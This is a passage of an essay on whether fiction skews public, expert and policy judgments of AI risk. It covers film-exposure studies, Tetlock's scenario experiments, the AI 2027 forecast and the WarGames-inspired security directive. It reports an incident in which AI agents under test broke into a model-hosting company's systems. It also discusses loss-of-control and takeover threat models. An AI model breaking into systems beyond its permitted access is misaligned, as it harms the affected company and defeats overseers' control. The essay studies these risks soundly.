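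The surveys of film viewing and attitudes share a self-selection problem, because respondents chose what they watched. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used national data to relate science fiction viewing to attitudes to AI. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* asked visitors to a London film event which robot films they had seen from a list, half of which were positive about robots and half negative. People who buy tickets to such an event are also an unusual group.

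*Great Expectations?*, a study of expectations about social robots, notes that people fear losing control of robots and being replaced by them, which are typical science fiction scenarios. This resemblance is weak evidence that science fiction films caused the fears, because engineers also worry about losing control of machines, and workers have worried about being replaced by machines since long before films existed.

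Markus Appel and colleagues avoided self-selection by assigning people to watch either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or an unrelated film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. They then tended to connect such robots more closely with themselves, which went with a greater willingness to buy or use one. The results were stable two weeks later. The film made robots more attractive, the opposite of what people usually fear from science fiction. However, the film directly changed only people's understanding of robots, and the links from understanding to willingness are correlations among the viewers.

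For her doctoral thesis, Stanislava Naneva showed people the same robots but varied whether they seemed real or fictional. People who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes to them and to robots in general. An indirect measure of attitudes, meant to detect feelings people don't report, showed no difference. Green and Brock's readers, by contrast, generally reacted the same way to a story whether or not they thought it was true. Whether something is presented as real or fictional may matter little for a story's message but more for how people feel about a machine.

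*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published until 2025, concluded that the effects of these representations are complex and depend heavily on context.

### Invented cases and real ones

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) tested something similar to Yudkowsky's Borg example, in which people judge a whole group by a few invented members. In two preregistered experiments, participants read about what one hypothetical AI or human assistant had done at work, then said what they thought of AI or human assistants as a group. People judged all AIs for the actions of one, even though that AI did not exist, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. The questions were about attitudes, though, so people may have come to think worse of AIs without expecting more harm from them.

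Real experience with a chatbot did not spread in this way. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had never used a chatbot. Some of them had a short conversation with one, which affected their feelings about AI locally but not globally. The two experiments don't show that invented AIs influence people more than real ones, because they addressed different questions and a short conversation is much less dramatic than a story about wrongdoing. A good test would describe the same act to everyone and tell half of them that it really happened.

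For *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about several AI dangers, including facial recognition errors and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one of them about an individual victim. They concluded that people who want to raise concern about AI should probably use vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was also the only one not based on a news report. This doesn't show that people prefer invented cases, since a nerve agent is also more frightening than a facial recognition error. Still, the result should trouble someone trying to judge risks, because an event that has happened is better evidence than one that has not.

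Accounts of real events can be persuasive too. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy Engagious, describes two rounds of tests. In the first, the message argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies had warned of them, and this convinced liberals more than conservatives. For the second, the consultants replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of a company that hosts AI models. They report that this had a sizeable persuasive effect. However, they had rewritten the messages between the rounds, and the incident was in the news, so the account may not explain the whole effect. People arguably should change their minds in response to the incident, since AI systems are more likely to do such a thing in a world where they are hard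 to control.

Bringing a scenario closer to someone's own life can also make it feel more real. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which people and an AI system together wrote personal episodes about distant policy problems, such as cuts in science funding. These episodes made the problems feel closer than an expert's scenario did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, and closer than writing about an unrelated subject did, by 0.80 and 0.90. Feeling closer to the problem went with a larger difference in attitudes in the experiment about satellites than in the one about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The researchers suggest that people's opinions about science funding may have been more settled. If that is right, stories about AI probably changed minds more easily before AI was in the news every day.

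Some views of AI barely change. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment that Menon and Zhang ran in March 2024. Respondents read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060, and Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation stubborn. The predictions were short and had no characters, so they may have been too dull to have an effect, though a date only two years away would matter to anyone who took it seriously.

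### Attitudes and probabilities

Most of the AI experiments measured attitudes, such as concern or willingness to use a robot, but Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments are about what people expect to happen. Someone can hate the idea of a robot war but think it impossible, or expect robots to replace most workers and look forward to it.

Attitudes may nevertheless affect estimates of risk. Yudkowsky's chapter describes experiments by Finucane and colleagues, who told people about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who learned that the risks were high also lowered their estimate of the benefits, and people who learned that the benefits were low raised their estimate of the risks, although the information gave them no reason to. They seemed to rely on a general feeling that the technology was good or bad, especially when they had little time. A film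 that makes AI seem unpleasant could raise estimates of danger in the same way, even for dangers it doesn't show, whereas Bostrom expects films to make those dangers feel less likely.

Researchers have measured changes in probability estimates, but mostly after arguments and talks rather than fiction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard book event with a talk and a conversation. Their median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so some may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. The talk also gave them arguments, which can be a good reason to change an estimate that much.

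AI Impacts, a research group, ran a larger test, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, which may contain mistakes, about 570 people took part, and reading arguments for AI risk without counterarguments raised their estimates by an average of 1.3 percent. With counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The answers, and how much they changed, also depended on whether people used a text box, a slider or buttons. If the summary is right, brief arguments have a small effect on estimates in a general sample, and the way a survey collects answers can matter as much.

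Cultivation research, the most relevant tradition for fiction, examines whether heavy television viewers come to see the real world as more like the world on television. It is close to good-story bias because it concerns years of exposure to many stories. Researchers distinguish effects on estimates, such as how common violent crime is, from effects on attitudes, such as distrust of strangers. Morgan and Shanahan's 1997 review, *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*, found a small average correlation of about 0.09, based on surveys in which people chose what to watch.

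*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) applies the method to AI, relating exposure to news and entertainment to people's numerical estimates of how AI will develop. Its subtitle refers to "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for the two kinds of media, so treating them as a single influence would be a mistake. As with the surveys of film viewing, the links are associations.

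| Study | Did people meet fiction? | Did researchers assign it at random? | Did they ask for a numerical estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Authority | A reminder of films | Yes | No |
| Appel | A full-length film | Yes | No |
| *The AI Double Standard* | A short invented case | Yes | No |
| *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* | Entertainment, over years | No | Yes |
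| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | No, a talk | No | Yes |

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to watch films about AI and then asked them, immediately afterwards and again months later, how likely an AI catastrophe is. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Some people would watch *The Terminator*, some *WarGames*, and some a film without AI. Everyone would then estimate the probability of a robot war, sudden extinction, a slow loss of human control, and an uneventful century, using the same format each time.

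If Bostrom is right, *The Terminator* would raise people's estimates for a robot war much more than their estimates for dangers it doesn't show. If it raised the estimates for all bad outcomes about equally, a general bad feeling about AI would be the better explanation. A fourth group could read a dull memo describing the events of *The Terminator* as a possibility. If their estimates rose as much as the viewers', the film would merely have given people an idea they had not considered, as Wei Dai suggested fiction can. If the viewers' estimates rose more, the difference would be the effect of the story.

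By the rule above, detecting an effect as large as the average in Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis would take about 130 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take 1,600. Another problem is that the validity of any experiment simulating future technology is open to serious doubt, as *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) discusses. People who have never thought about the probability of human extinction may make up a number on the spot, and the film might change that number without changing any belief they would act on.

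Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only the effect of one more film on people who have already seen several. Bostrom's claim is about a lifetime of stories, which researchers can't assign at random. They could compare countries or generations that grew up with different films, but those people also grew up with different technology, schools and news.

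## Whether fiction skews experts' views of AI risk

Most participants in the experiments on stories were students or members of the public. AI researchers know far more about AI, which may protect them. But scientists and engineers also commonly like science fiction, as the artist and scholar Dejan Grba complains in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). Stories could affect experts' views by suggesting which dangers to consider, supplying the words for those dangers, or encouraging researchers to write forecasts as stories.

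### Which dangers experts think of

Poets and novelists imagined human extinction before most scientists took it seriously. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, mentions Byron's 1816 poem "Darkness", about a lifeless Earth, and Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*, in which a plague kills nearly everyone. It traces the first mention of autonomous machines causing a catastrophe to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler, who also wrote novels. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could wipe out humanity was the eventual running down of the universe.

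An idea is no less likely to be true because a novelist had it first. A character in Jules Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon* expects an enormous boiler to blow up the Earth one day. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* in 1914. Nobody could have told which writer was right by comparing the novels. People now worry about the bombs and not the boiler because of what physicists have learned since.

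Beard and Torres say that early reading of such fiction has "undoubtedly" been a strong influence on many scholars of existential risk. They offer no data for this, and a novel can lead someone to take up a subject without changing their estimates. They also cite Bostrom's good-story bias as a reason to distrust the scenarios novelists choose.

There is a little direct evidence about AI researchers. Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 of them in Britain about what they read for pleasure. *What AI researchers read* describes the study as a pilot. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, Dillon (2022) reports that one researcher said Asimov's robot stories were a key reason she wanted to work on robots. Another said his team had read William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* while working on network technology, and that it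 made them want a cooler interface but didn't give them their research ideas. Others used novels to think about the societies their work might lead to. These novels included Iain M. Banks's Culture series, in which very intelligent machines look after a contented civilization.

Dillon warns that stories about fiction inspiring inventions are often wrong. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people say. His fictional space elevator did influence Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a way of hauling things into space.

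These interviews show that fiction affects some researchers' careers and daydreams. They provide little evidence about its effect on views of risk, because people can only report the influences they remember. If good-story bias works as Bostrom supposes, a researcher would find a robot war easy to imagine without knowing that a film was the reason. Literature can also influence a scientist in ways unrelated to robots. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, to argue that Simon's general reading influenced his life and work.

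The clearest known case of an expert drawing a specific conclusion from a novel is Yudkowsky's defence of Vinge's character Tunç. He noticed the mistake himself, so it is hard to know how many similar mistakes have gone unnoticed.

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, thinks popular fiction can anchor people to extreme or misleading pictures of AI, partly because nobody holds a novelist responsible for a bad forecast. Films also need something to show, so their AIs tend to be robots or androids rather than algorithms or computer networks. But Avin also says that experts' predictions tend to turn out badly, and most of his explanations don't involve fiction. Trends change direction, effects feed back on their causes, and each expert sees only part of the subject. Economists, for example, write about jobs, and philosophers about the nature of intelligence. Experts' training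 may limit which dangers they consider more than any film does.

Experts also favour familiar dangers in fields that films rarely cover. One chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) describes horizon scanning, in which specialists try to spot new threats early. In conservation scans, participants propose issues anonymously, score them, investigate some outside their own expertise, discuss them, and score them again. Even when the organisers ask for novel issues, participants tend to choose well-known ones. The chapter recommends asking everyone which issues they have already heard of, so that organisers can drop the well-known ones. When researchers questioned 12 global conservation organisations in 2010, 77 percent had not heard of the microplastics problem, which is now famous.

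This supports one step in Bostrom's argument by suggesting that experts take dangers more seriously when they are familiar. But the conservation experts had presumably become familiar with the issues through journals and colleagues. If the same is true of AI researchers, their colleagues' papers may distort their list of dangers as much as science fiction does.

### Words that came from fiction

The novelist Vinge popularised the word "Singularity", which became part of the vocabulary of AI risk. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to help bring the Singularity about. He later decided that AI could destroy humanity. The word can't have determined whether he expected a good outcome, since he hoped for the Singularity before he came to fear AI. It may have encouraged him to assume that the change would be sudden, which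 is part of the word's meaning, but he could also have got that assumption elsewhere. The mathematician Jack Good had already argued that a machine able to improve itself would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Shared reading can also mark who belongs to a group. One of Britain's major AI research centres has named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher told Dillon's team that she took the names as a sign that she should read both writers. Dillon worries that this excludes people who haven't read them. People may also need less persuading that a scenario is possible if they have all read a novel about it, though nobody has tested this.

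Researchers also mention films to reject them. Some of those Dillon interviewed bring up *The Terminator* with the public to explain why it misrepresents the science. A researcher who uses the film's vocabulary therefore doesn't necessarily believe its plot.

No study seems to have measured whether such words change experts' probability estimates. In Carpenter's survey of the public, the label "killer robots" had no effect. Vocabulary is the possible influence with the least evidence.

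### What happened when experts imagined scenarios

Writing scenarios is an established way of thinking about the future. Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, said that scenarios could provide "ersatz experience" of situations with no clear precedent, such as nuclear war, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). This substitute experience seems very similar to fictional evidence, but it can be harmless when used for planning. A government that rehearses a pandemic may find that its hospitals have too few ventilators, which is useful to know however unlikely the rehearsed pandemic was. The rehearsal becomes a problem when people use it to judge how likely the event is.

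The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Consultants had been selling scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that imagining several futures should make people less sure of any one. Tetlock asked political experts, only some of whom specialised in the country concerned, to imagine different futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results on Econlib (2006) but doesn't say how many experts took part.

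Before the exercise, the probabilities that the experts gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent. Tetlock argues that once the experts had replaced a vague possibility with specific events, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta flirting with the United States, it became "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

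An invented example shows why this error is hard to repair. Suppose an expert begins with these probabilities for Canada, then imagines each future in detail:

| Outcome | Before | After | After, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 65% | 41% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest stays together | 15% | 40% | 25% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest breaks up | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Some other breakup | 5% | 23% | 15% |
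| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Dividing each figure by 1.58 brings the total back to 100 percent, but her probability that Canada will stay together has still fallen from 70 to 41 percent. Tetlock found a similar effect in the real answers, where the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that didn't happen and so made them less accurate.

The experts most affected were those Tetlock called foxes, specialists who drew on many ideas and doubted simple explanations. Hedgehogs, by contrast, explained most things by one big theory and tended to dismiss odd hypotheticals. Foxes were generally better forecasters and learned more from surprises. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes changed their probabilities after a surprising event by about 59 percent as much as the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. Perhaps the same willingness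 to change their minds made foxes respond to imagined events as well as real ones.

This is the best evidence that stories can mislead experts, and it suggests that well-informed, open-minded people are at particular risk. The stories were not films, though, and one was about the Japanese economy, so the effect doesn't seem to require robots or much drama. It comes from working out a possibility in detail, which is also a normal part of studying a risk.

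An AI researcher who spends a year writing takeover scenarios, and none about an uneventful century, may raise her estimate of the probability of takeover without noticing anything wrong. Tetlock's experts could have noticed their error by adding up their probabilities and seeing that the total exceeded 100 percent. She can't make that check unless she also estimates the probabilities of all the other outcomes.

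Later training tried to prevent this error. In a forecasting project that began after Tetlock's book, some participants learned to develop scenarios and were taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. Others learned probabilistic reasoning. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare exception to the general finding that teaching people to overcome their biases does little good. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, the think tank RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus propose combining the two skills. Specialists would write scenarios and break them down into specific questions, and forecasters would estimate the probabilities of the answers.

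### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast about AI written as a story. It describes how companies might build superhuman AI, with one ending in which the AI kills nearly everyone and another in which people keep control. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the others' material to make it more engaging.

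The group chose to write a story partly because the heads of AI companies were predicting superintelligence within a few years, and few people had described in any detail what that would look like. Eli Lifland, one of the five writers, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. He agreed that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thought it valuable to work out specific hypotheses in detail, even if any particular one is unlikely. A specific claim can also turn out to be plainly wrong, so other people can learn from checking it.

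That answers the objection from the conjunction rule, provided that readers treat the story as one possibility among many. The group called its forecast a "best guess", based on trends, war games and advice from experts. In its announcement, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, said they were "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality". The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing, so he thought things were about as likely to take longer as to happen sooner. A story can't easily include that uncertainty. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander put it in a subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so someone who remembers only the title will remember one year.

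Alexander defended the method by pointing to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, about two years earlier than in the scenario. An AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years early, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. This is an impressive record for a five-year forecast, and it shows that a story can be useful even when some of its details are false. But it is one forecaster's record, described by a collaborator. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers are more likely to hear about the one who did well.

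Critics have attacked the speed of events in *AI 2027*. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls its predictions "way off" and offers different ones, including that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The Hugging Face incident already makes the first of these look doubtful. Still, the critic was right to answer with predictions, because complaining that the story is too vivid would not have shown how likely it is.

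In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted for 2025. If the whole scenario ran at that pace, events it places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after about 49 months (32 ÷ 0.65), in the spring of 2029. This estimate is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI systems begin to do AI research.

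The errors went in both directions. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, the group acknowledged that its early 2025 estimate of uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the work of people developing it, had been too high. When the group published, the research organisation METR had not yet released its study finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, as one member of the group pointed out on the blog Second Thoughts.

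This is roughly the pattern good-story bias would predict, but three cases picked out after the results were known are far too few to show a bias. Uplift drives the plot, since AI that speeds up AI research makes everything else in the story happen so fast. Company revenue is dull, and it turned out higher than predicted. The propaganda predicted in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, which never appeared, would also have made good drama. However, the missing METR study explains the uplift estimate well enough. A proper test would have people who don't know the outcomes rate how dramatic each prediction is, then check whether the more dramatic ones did worse.

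Forecasters who don't write fiction also misjudge the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters who overshot should not, as a group, change their views much as a result. In 2026, by contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. This is a different error from the ones Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. An expert can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right, or too alarmed, about what it will do to people.

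### Threat models and film plots

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers misuse by criminals and hostile groups, failures of AI systems themselves, and effects on society as a whole. Some risks in these categories are familiar from films, but others aren't, which suggests that films don't determine which dangers experts consider.

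| Threat | Closest familiar film | How the film differs |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of an AI system | *The Terminator*, *2001* | The characters soon know who the enemy is |
| AI helps criminals break into computers | *WarGames* | A teenager breaks in without any help from AI |
| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | *Contagion* | The virus has a natural origin |
| People lose their work or stop thinking for themselves | *WALL-E* | The ship's autopilot is a villain, and the captain switches it off |
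| Fraud using fake voices and images | None | |

Loss of control is the only risk on the list that film audiences would immediately recognise, and experts disagree more about it than about fraud, which already happens. The other entries are based on incidents, tests of AI systems and ordinary knowledge of crime and economics. This fits the mismatch that Sci-fi interfaces found between AI manifestos and films.

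*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people could slowly lose control, a threat even further from any film. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI systems do most of the work, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Each step could be legal and profitable, and no machine has to rebel, but people might eventually be unable to change course.

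Researchers have therefore managed to think of dangers that make poor films, both here and elsewhere. One chapter in Beard and Hobson's anthology is titled "Governing Boring Apocalypses", and another argues that fairly small volcanic eruptions could cause a global disaster if they happened near vital ports or factories. But the editors think stories still influence the field somewhat. They point out that the idea of an AI that destroys humanity because its makers were in a hurry resembles the ancient flood myth, in which one disaster punishes people for their faults. They think researchers could equally describe slow disasters that nobody is to blame for, although these are "not such good stories".

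The resemblance to the flood is weak evidence about where an idea came from and no evidence about whether it is true. Haste has caused many real disasters. Beard and Hobson also offer a simpler explanation for the attention to AI. The people who brought the field together around 2000 were transhumanists, who hoped that technology would greatly improve human beings and feared that uncontrolled AI would ruin their plans, so they might have worried about AI even without films about it.

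### Arguments that don't need the stories

Experts can reply that they reach their views through arguments that don't depend on films like *The Terminator*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, starts from the fact that AI programs pursue fixed goals very efficiently. If people leave something out of the goal, a more capable program may do more damage to whatever they left out. Critics can challenge any step of this argument, and no step relies on a story.

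Grba, who thinks science fiction has done much to encourage bad speculation about AI, also objects to Bostrom's arguments. He sees no reason why software with a set goal would invent the idea of domination and make that its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's giant calculator takes control only because that helps with the calculation. Grba's objection would work well against Skynet, so film plots may have influenced his own reading of Bostrom.

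His other objection is much stronger. He says Bostrom explains what a superintelligent program might do but assumes that one can be built, without explaining how. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree on this point. They can settle it, if at all, only by studying what AI systems can do and how they improve, and fiction has no bearing on it. The same is true of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares.

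The reply is convincing on whether a given argument is sound, but less so on which arguments experts choose to construct. A researcher could spend ten years carefully checking every step of her account of a sudden takeover because that was the danger she found easiest to imagine at fifteen. The account might be entirely correct, but she might still have overlooked duller threats, and checking her argument would not reveal that. Argument and imagination are also hard to separate, because people have to picture a scenario to judge whether its steps are plausible, and doing so made Tetlock's experts less accurate.

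### A study of experts

Nobody seems to have tested whether fiction changes AI experts' estimates of risk. A survey comparing experts who like science fiction with those who don't would have the same self-selection problem as the surveys of film viewers. An interest in fiction may also lead someone to study AI catastrophe.

A better study would ask several hundred experts to list the AI dangers they think most deserve research, before showing them anything. The organisers could then compare these lists with the plots of well-known films and with a list from a horizon scan that excluded familiar issues. If experts regularly omitted threats rated as serious in the scan, and most of the omitted threats were also absent from the films, that would be evidence that stories limit what experts consider. It would not be proof, because the same threats might also be missing from the journals.

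The organisers would then randomly assign each expert to read either a new scenario in the style of *AI 2027*, a plain memo making the same claims with the same dates, or nothing about AI. The scenario would have to be new because many of the experts have read *AI 2027*. Everyone would give a separate probability for each of several outcomes, including an uneventful decade, and the organisers would check whether the totals went above 100 percent. If the memo raised the totals as much as the scenario did, the cause would be thinking about details, as in Tetlock's exercise, and not the storytelling.

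Even a clear difference between the groups would not show which was nearer the truth, because the scenario might have corrected estimates that were too low. Tetlock knew what had happened to Canada, so he could say that his experts had become less accurate. A study of AI experts would need some questions that would be settled within a year or two, such as whether a particular kind of accident will occur, so that the organisers could score each group. Accuracy on those questions would then have to stand in for accuracy about a catastrophe, which nobody can score in advance.

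## Whether fiction skews policymakers' views of AI risk

An AI researcher who overestimates a dramatic danger may waste years of her own work, but a president or legislator who does so can spend public money on it and write the mistake into law, usually after much less study. The complaint that governments plan for threats that resemble film plots began in counterterrorism, with Bruce Schneier's idea of the "movie-plot threat."

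### Movie-plot threats

Schneier (2005), in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, accused American officials of defending against particular plots instead of terrorism in general. People imagined crop dusters spreading anthrax, a contaminated milk supply, and terrorist scuba divers. His main objection was that defending against one plot works only if the government guesses right. If it spends billions protecting subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money.

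Suppose a terrorist has 20 equally attractive targets and the government makes one impossible to attack. If he picks a target at random, the chance of a successful attack falls by 5 percent. If he notices the guards and goes elsewhere, it doesn't fall. If the same money instead paid for detective work that caught one terrorist in five, the chance would fall by 20 percent whatever the target. These invented numbers illustrate why Schneier wanted more spending on intelligence, investigation and emergency response.

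Several of his examples started with real attacks rather than films. Officials banned small sharp objects from planes because the hijackers of September 2001 had used them. Passengers had to take off their shoes because Richard Reid had hidden a bomb in his. After the London bombings of 2005, police began searching people entering subways. A real attack, unlike a film, proves that such an attack is possible, but terrorists don't have to repeat it. Officials can therefore plan too narrowly even when fiction doesn't influence them.

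Policymakers may also adopt policies that resemble a film's plot without believing that the plot is likely. Schneier pointed out that politicians want to do something visible, and voting for missile defence looks better in a campaign than voting for intelligence funding. A manager who switches off mobile phones in his own tunnel has done his job even if terrorists bomb a different one. Security officials also know the public will judge them in hindsight. So a policy that resembles a film is weak evidence that a film changed anyone's mind.

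The objection that narrow precautions depend on guessing the right threat applies best to opponents who adapt. Criminals who use AI can switch to a method that nobody has blocked, and a capable misaligned system might do the same. An ordinary software fault doesn't adapt to defences, so a narrow precaution against a known fault can be worth the money.

### Science fiction writers as advisers

The 9/11 Commission named imagination as one of four kinds of government failure and wanted agencies to make imagining new threats routine. It also reported that Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, credited Tom Clancy's novels more than intelligence warnings for his awareness that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. The Department of Homeland Security later asked science fiction writers to think of ways terrorists might attack. This is a reasonable use of fiction if officials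 lack ideas.

Schneier thought the exercise was embarrassing. In a 2009 column that Boing Boing quotes, he denied that the attacks had been a failure of imagination. He blamed poor central coordination and poor local control within the FBI, along with some luck for the attackers. Clarke's case partly supports him, since Clarke had the right idea and the attacks still succeeded.

Schneier also argued that the exercise would distort officials' estimates. People asked to list threats think of the important ones first. When pushed for more, they reach the far-fetched ones, which are then the freshest in their minds. Science fiction writers also make these ideas vivid, which makes them seem even more likely. Tetlock's experts made the same kind of error without fiction writers being involved, as every future they imagined came to seem more probable.

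Officials could still collect ideas from novelists if they had a good way of sorting them. Schneier (2009), in *Research on Movie-Plot Threats*, drew attention to a method by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. Planners first ask whether a new threat is a "niche threat" that existing security work can cover, then rank the remaining threats by how easily attackers could carry them out. For example, ordinary food inspection might be enough to cover a novelist's idea for poisoning milk. Ranking AI threats is harder, because people disagree about whether the worst attacks are possible at all.

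### *WarGames* and the computer-security directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager uses his home computer to break into the system at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone, which cites the Reagan Library's list of films he saw.

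Four days later Reagan described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. According to an extract from Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* on the Barnes & Noble website, Vessey came back a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings led to NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

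This is close to an ideal use of fiction, because the film prompted Reagan to ask a question and he put it to people who could find the answer. Vessey's staff passed it to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham answered quickly, so he probably knew about the problem already. Reagan then believed in the danger because of Latham's answer rather than the film.

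Others had known for years that outsiders could break into military computers. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston says that the computer scientist Willis Ware had been warning the Defense Department about computer break-ins and that it had ignored him. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, Reagan received briefings in 1981 on how a president would command nuclear forces, including one aboard the airborne command post. After those briefings, he was still unsure whether an outsider could get into the computers.

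The film was right about this weakness because its writers had asked Ware. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote it with Walter Parkes, recalls Ware telling them that the military's claim to have isolated computers was "a load of malarkey", since some staff left a way in to work from home at weekends. This part of the plot meets the philosophers' condition for being non-accidentally true, because the writers would probably have written a different film if Ware had told them that nobody could get in. Anyone at the Pentagon could have learned the same thing in more detail from Ware, but the film got the president's attention and Ware's warnings apparently had not.

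The real threat differed from the film's plot. Kaplan reports that the directive described foreign intelligence agencies as already breaking into government and industry systems "extensively", and said that terrorists and criminals could do it too. Nothing in his account suggests that a break-in could have started a war. The directive was mainly about spying, so it fitted the real threat much better than the film did. Its most disputed part made the NSA responsible for the security of all these computers. Congressman Jack Brooks objected to letting a spy agency into Americans' daily lives, and Congress passed his bill to take that power away. The film had nothing to do with this problem, since Latham had drafted the directive and knew what the NSA could do.

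Bankston says that congressional committees watched clips of *WarGames* while they considered the first federal laws against hacking, and that the film was part of the case for them. Congress's response was closer to the film's plot, because criminal penalties may deter an American teenager but are unlikely to deter a foreign spy. However, a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in 1983, so the law might have looked much the same without the film.

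Reagan's taste for science fiction may have served him less well on missile defence. Bankston says the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle directly inspired the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to destroy Soviet missiles with lasers, satellites and other weapons. He adds that the administration spent enormous sums on the idea, which was far ahead of the technology and still is. If he is right, fiction led Reagan to a very doubtful project as well as a sound question about military computers. Officials could find out within a week whether someone could break into a military computer, but nobody could check so quickly whether a missile shield would ever work. Predictions about superintelligence are also hard to check quickly.

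### *Mission: Impossible* and the Biden order

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, in the months before signing an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Fortune, 2023).

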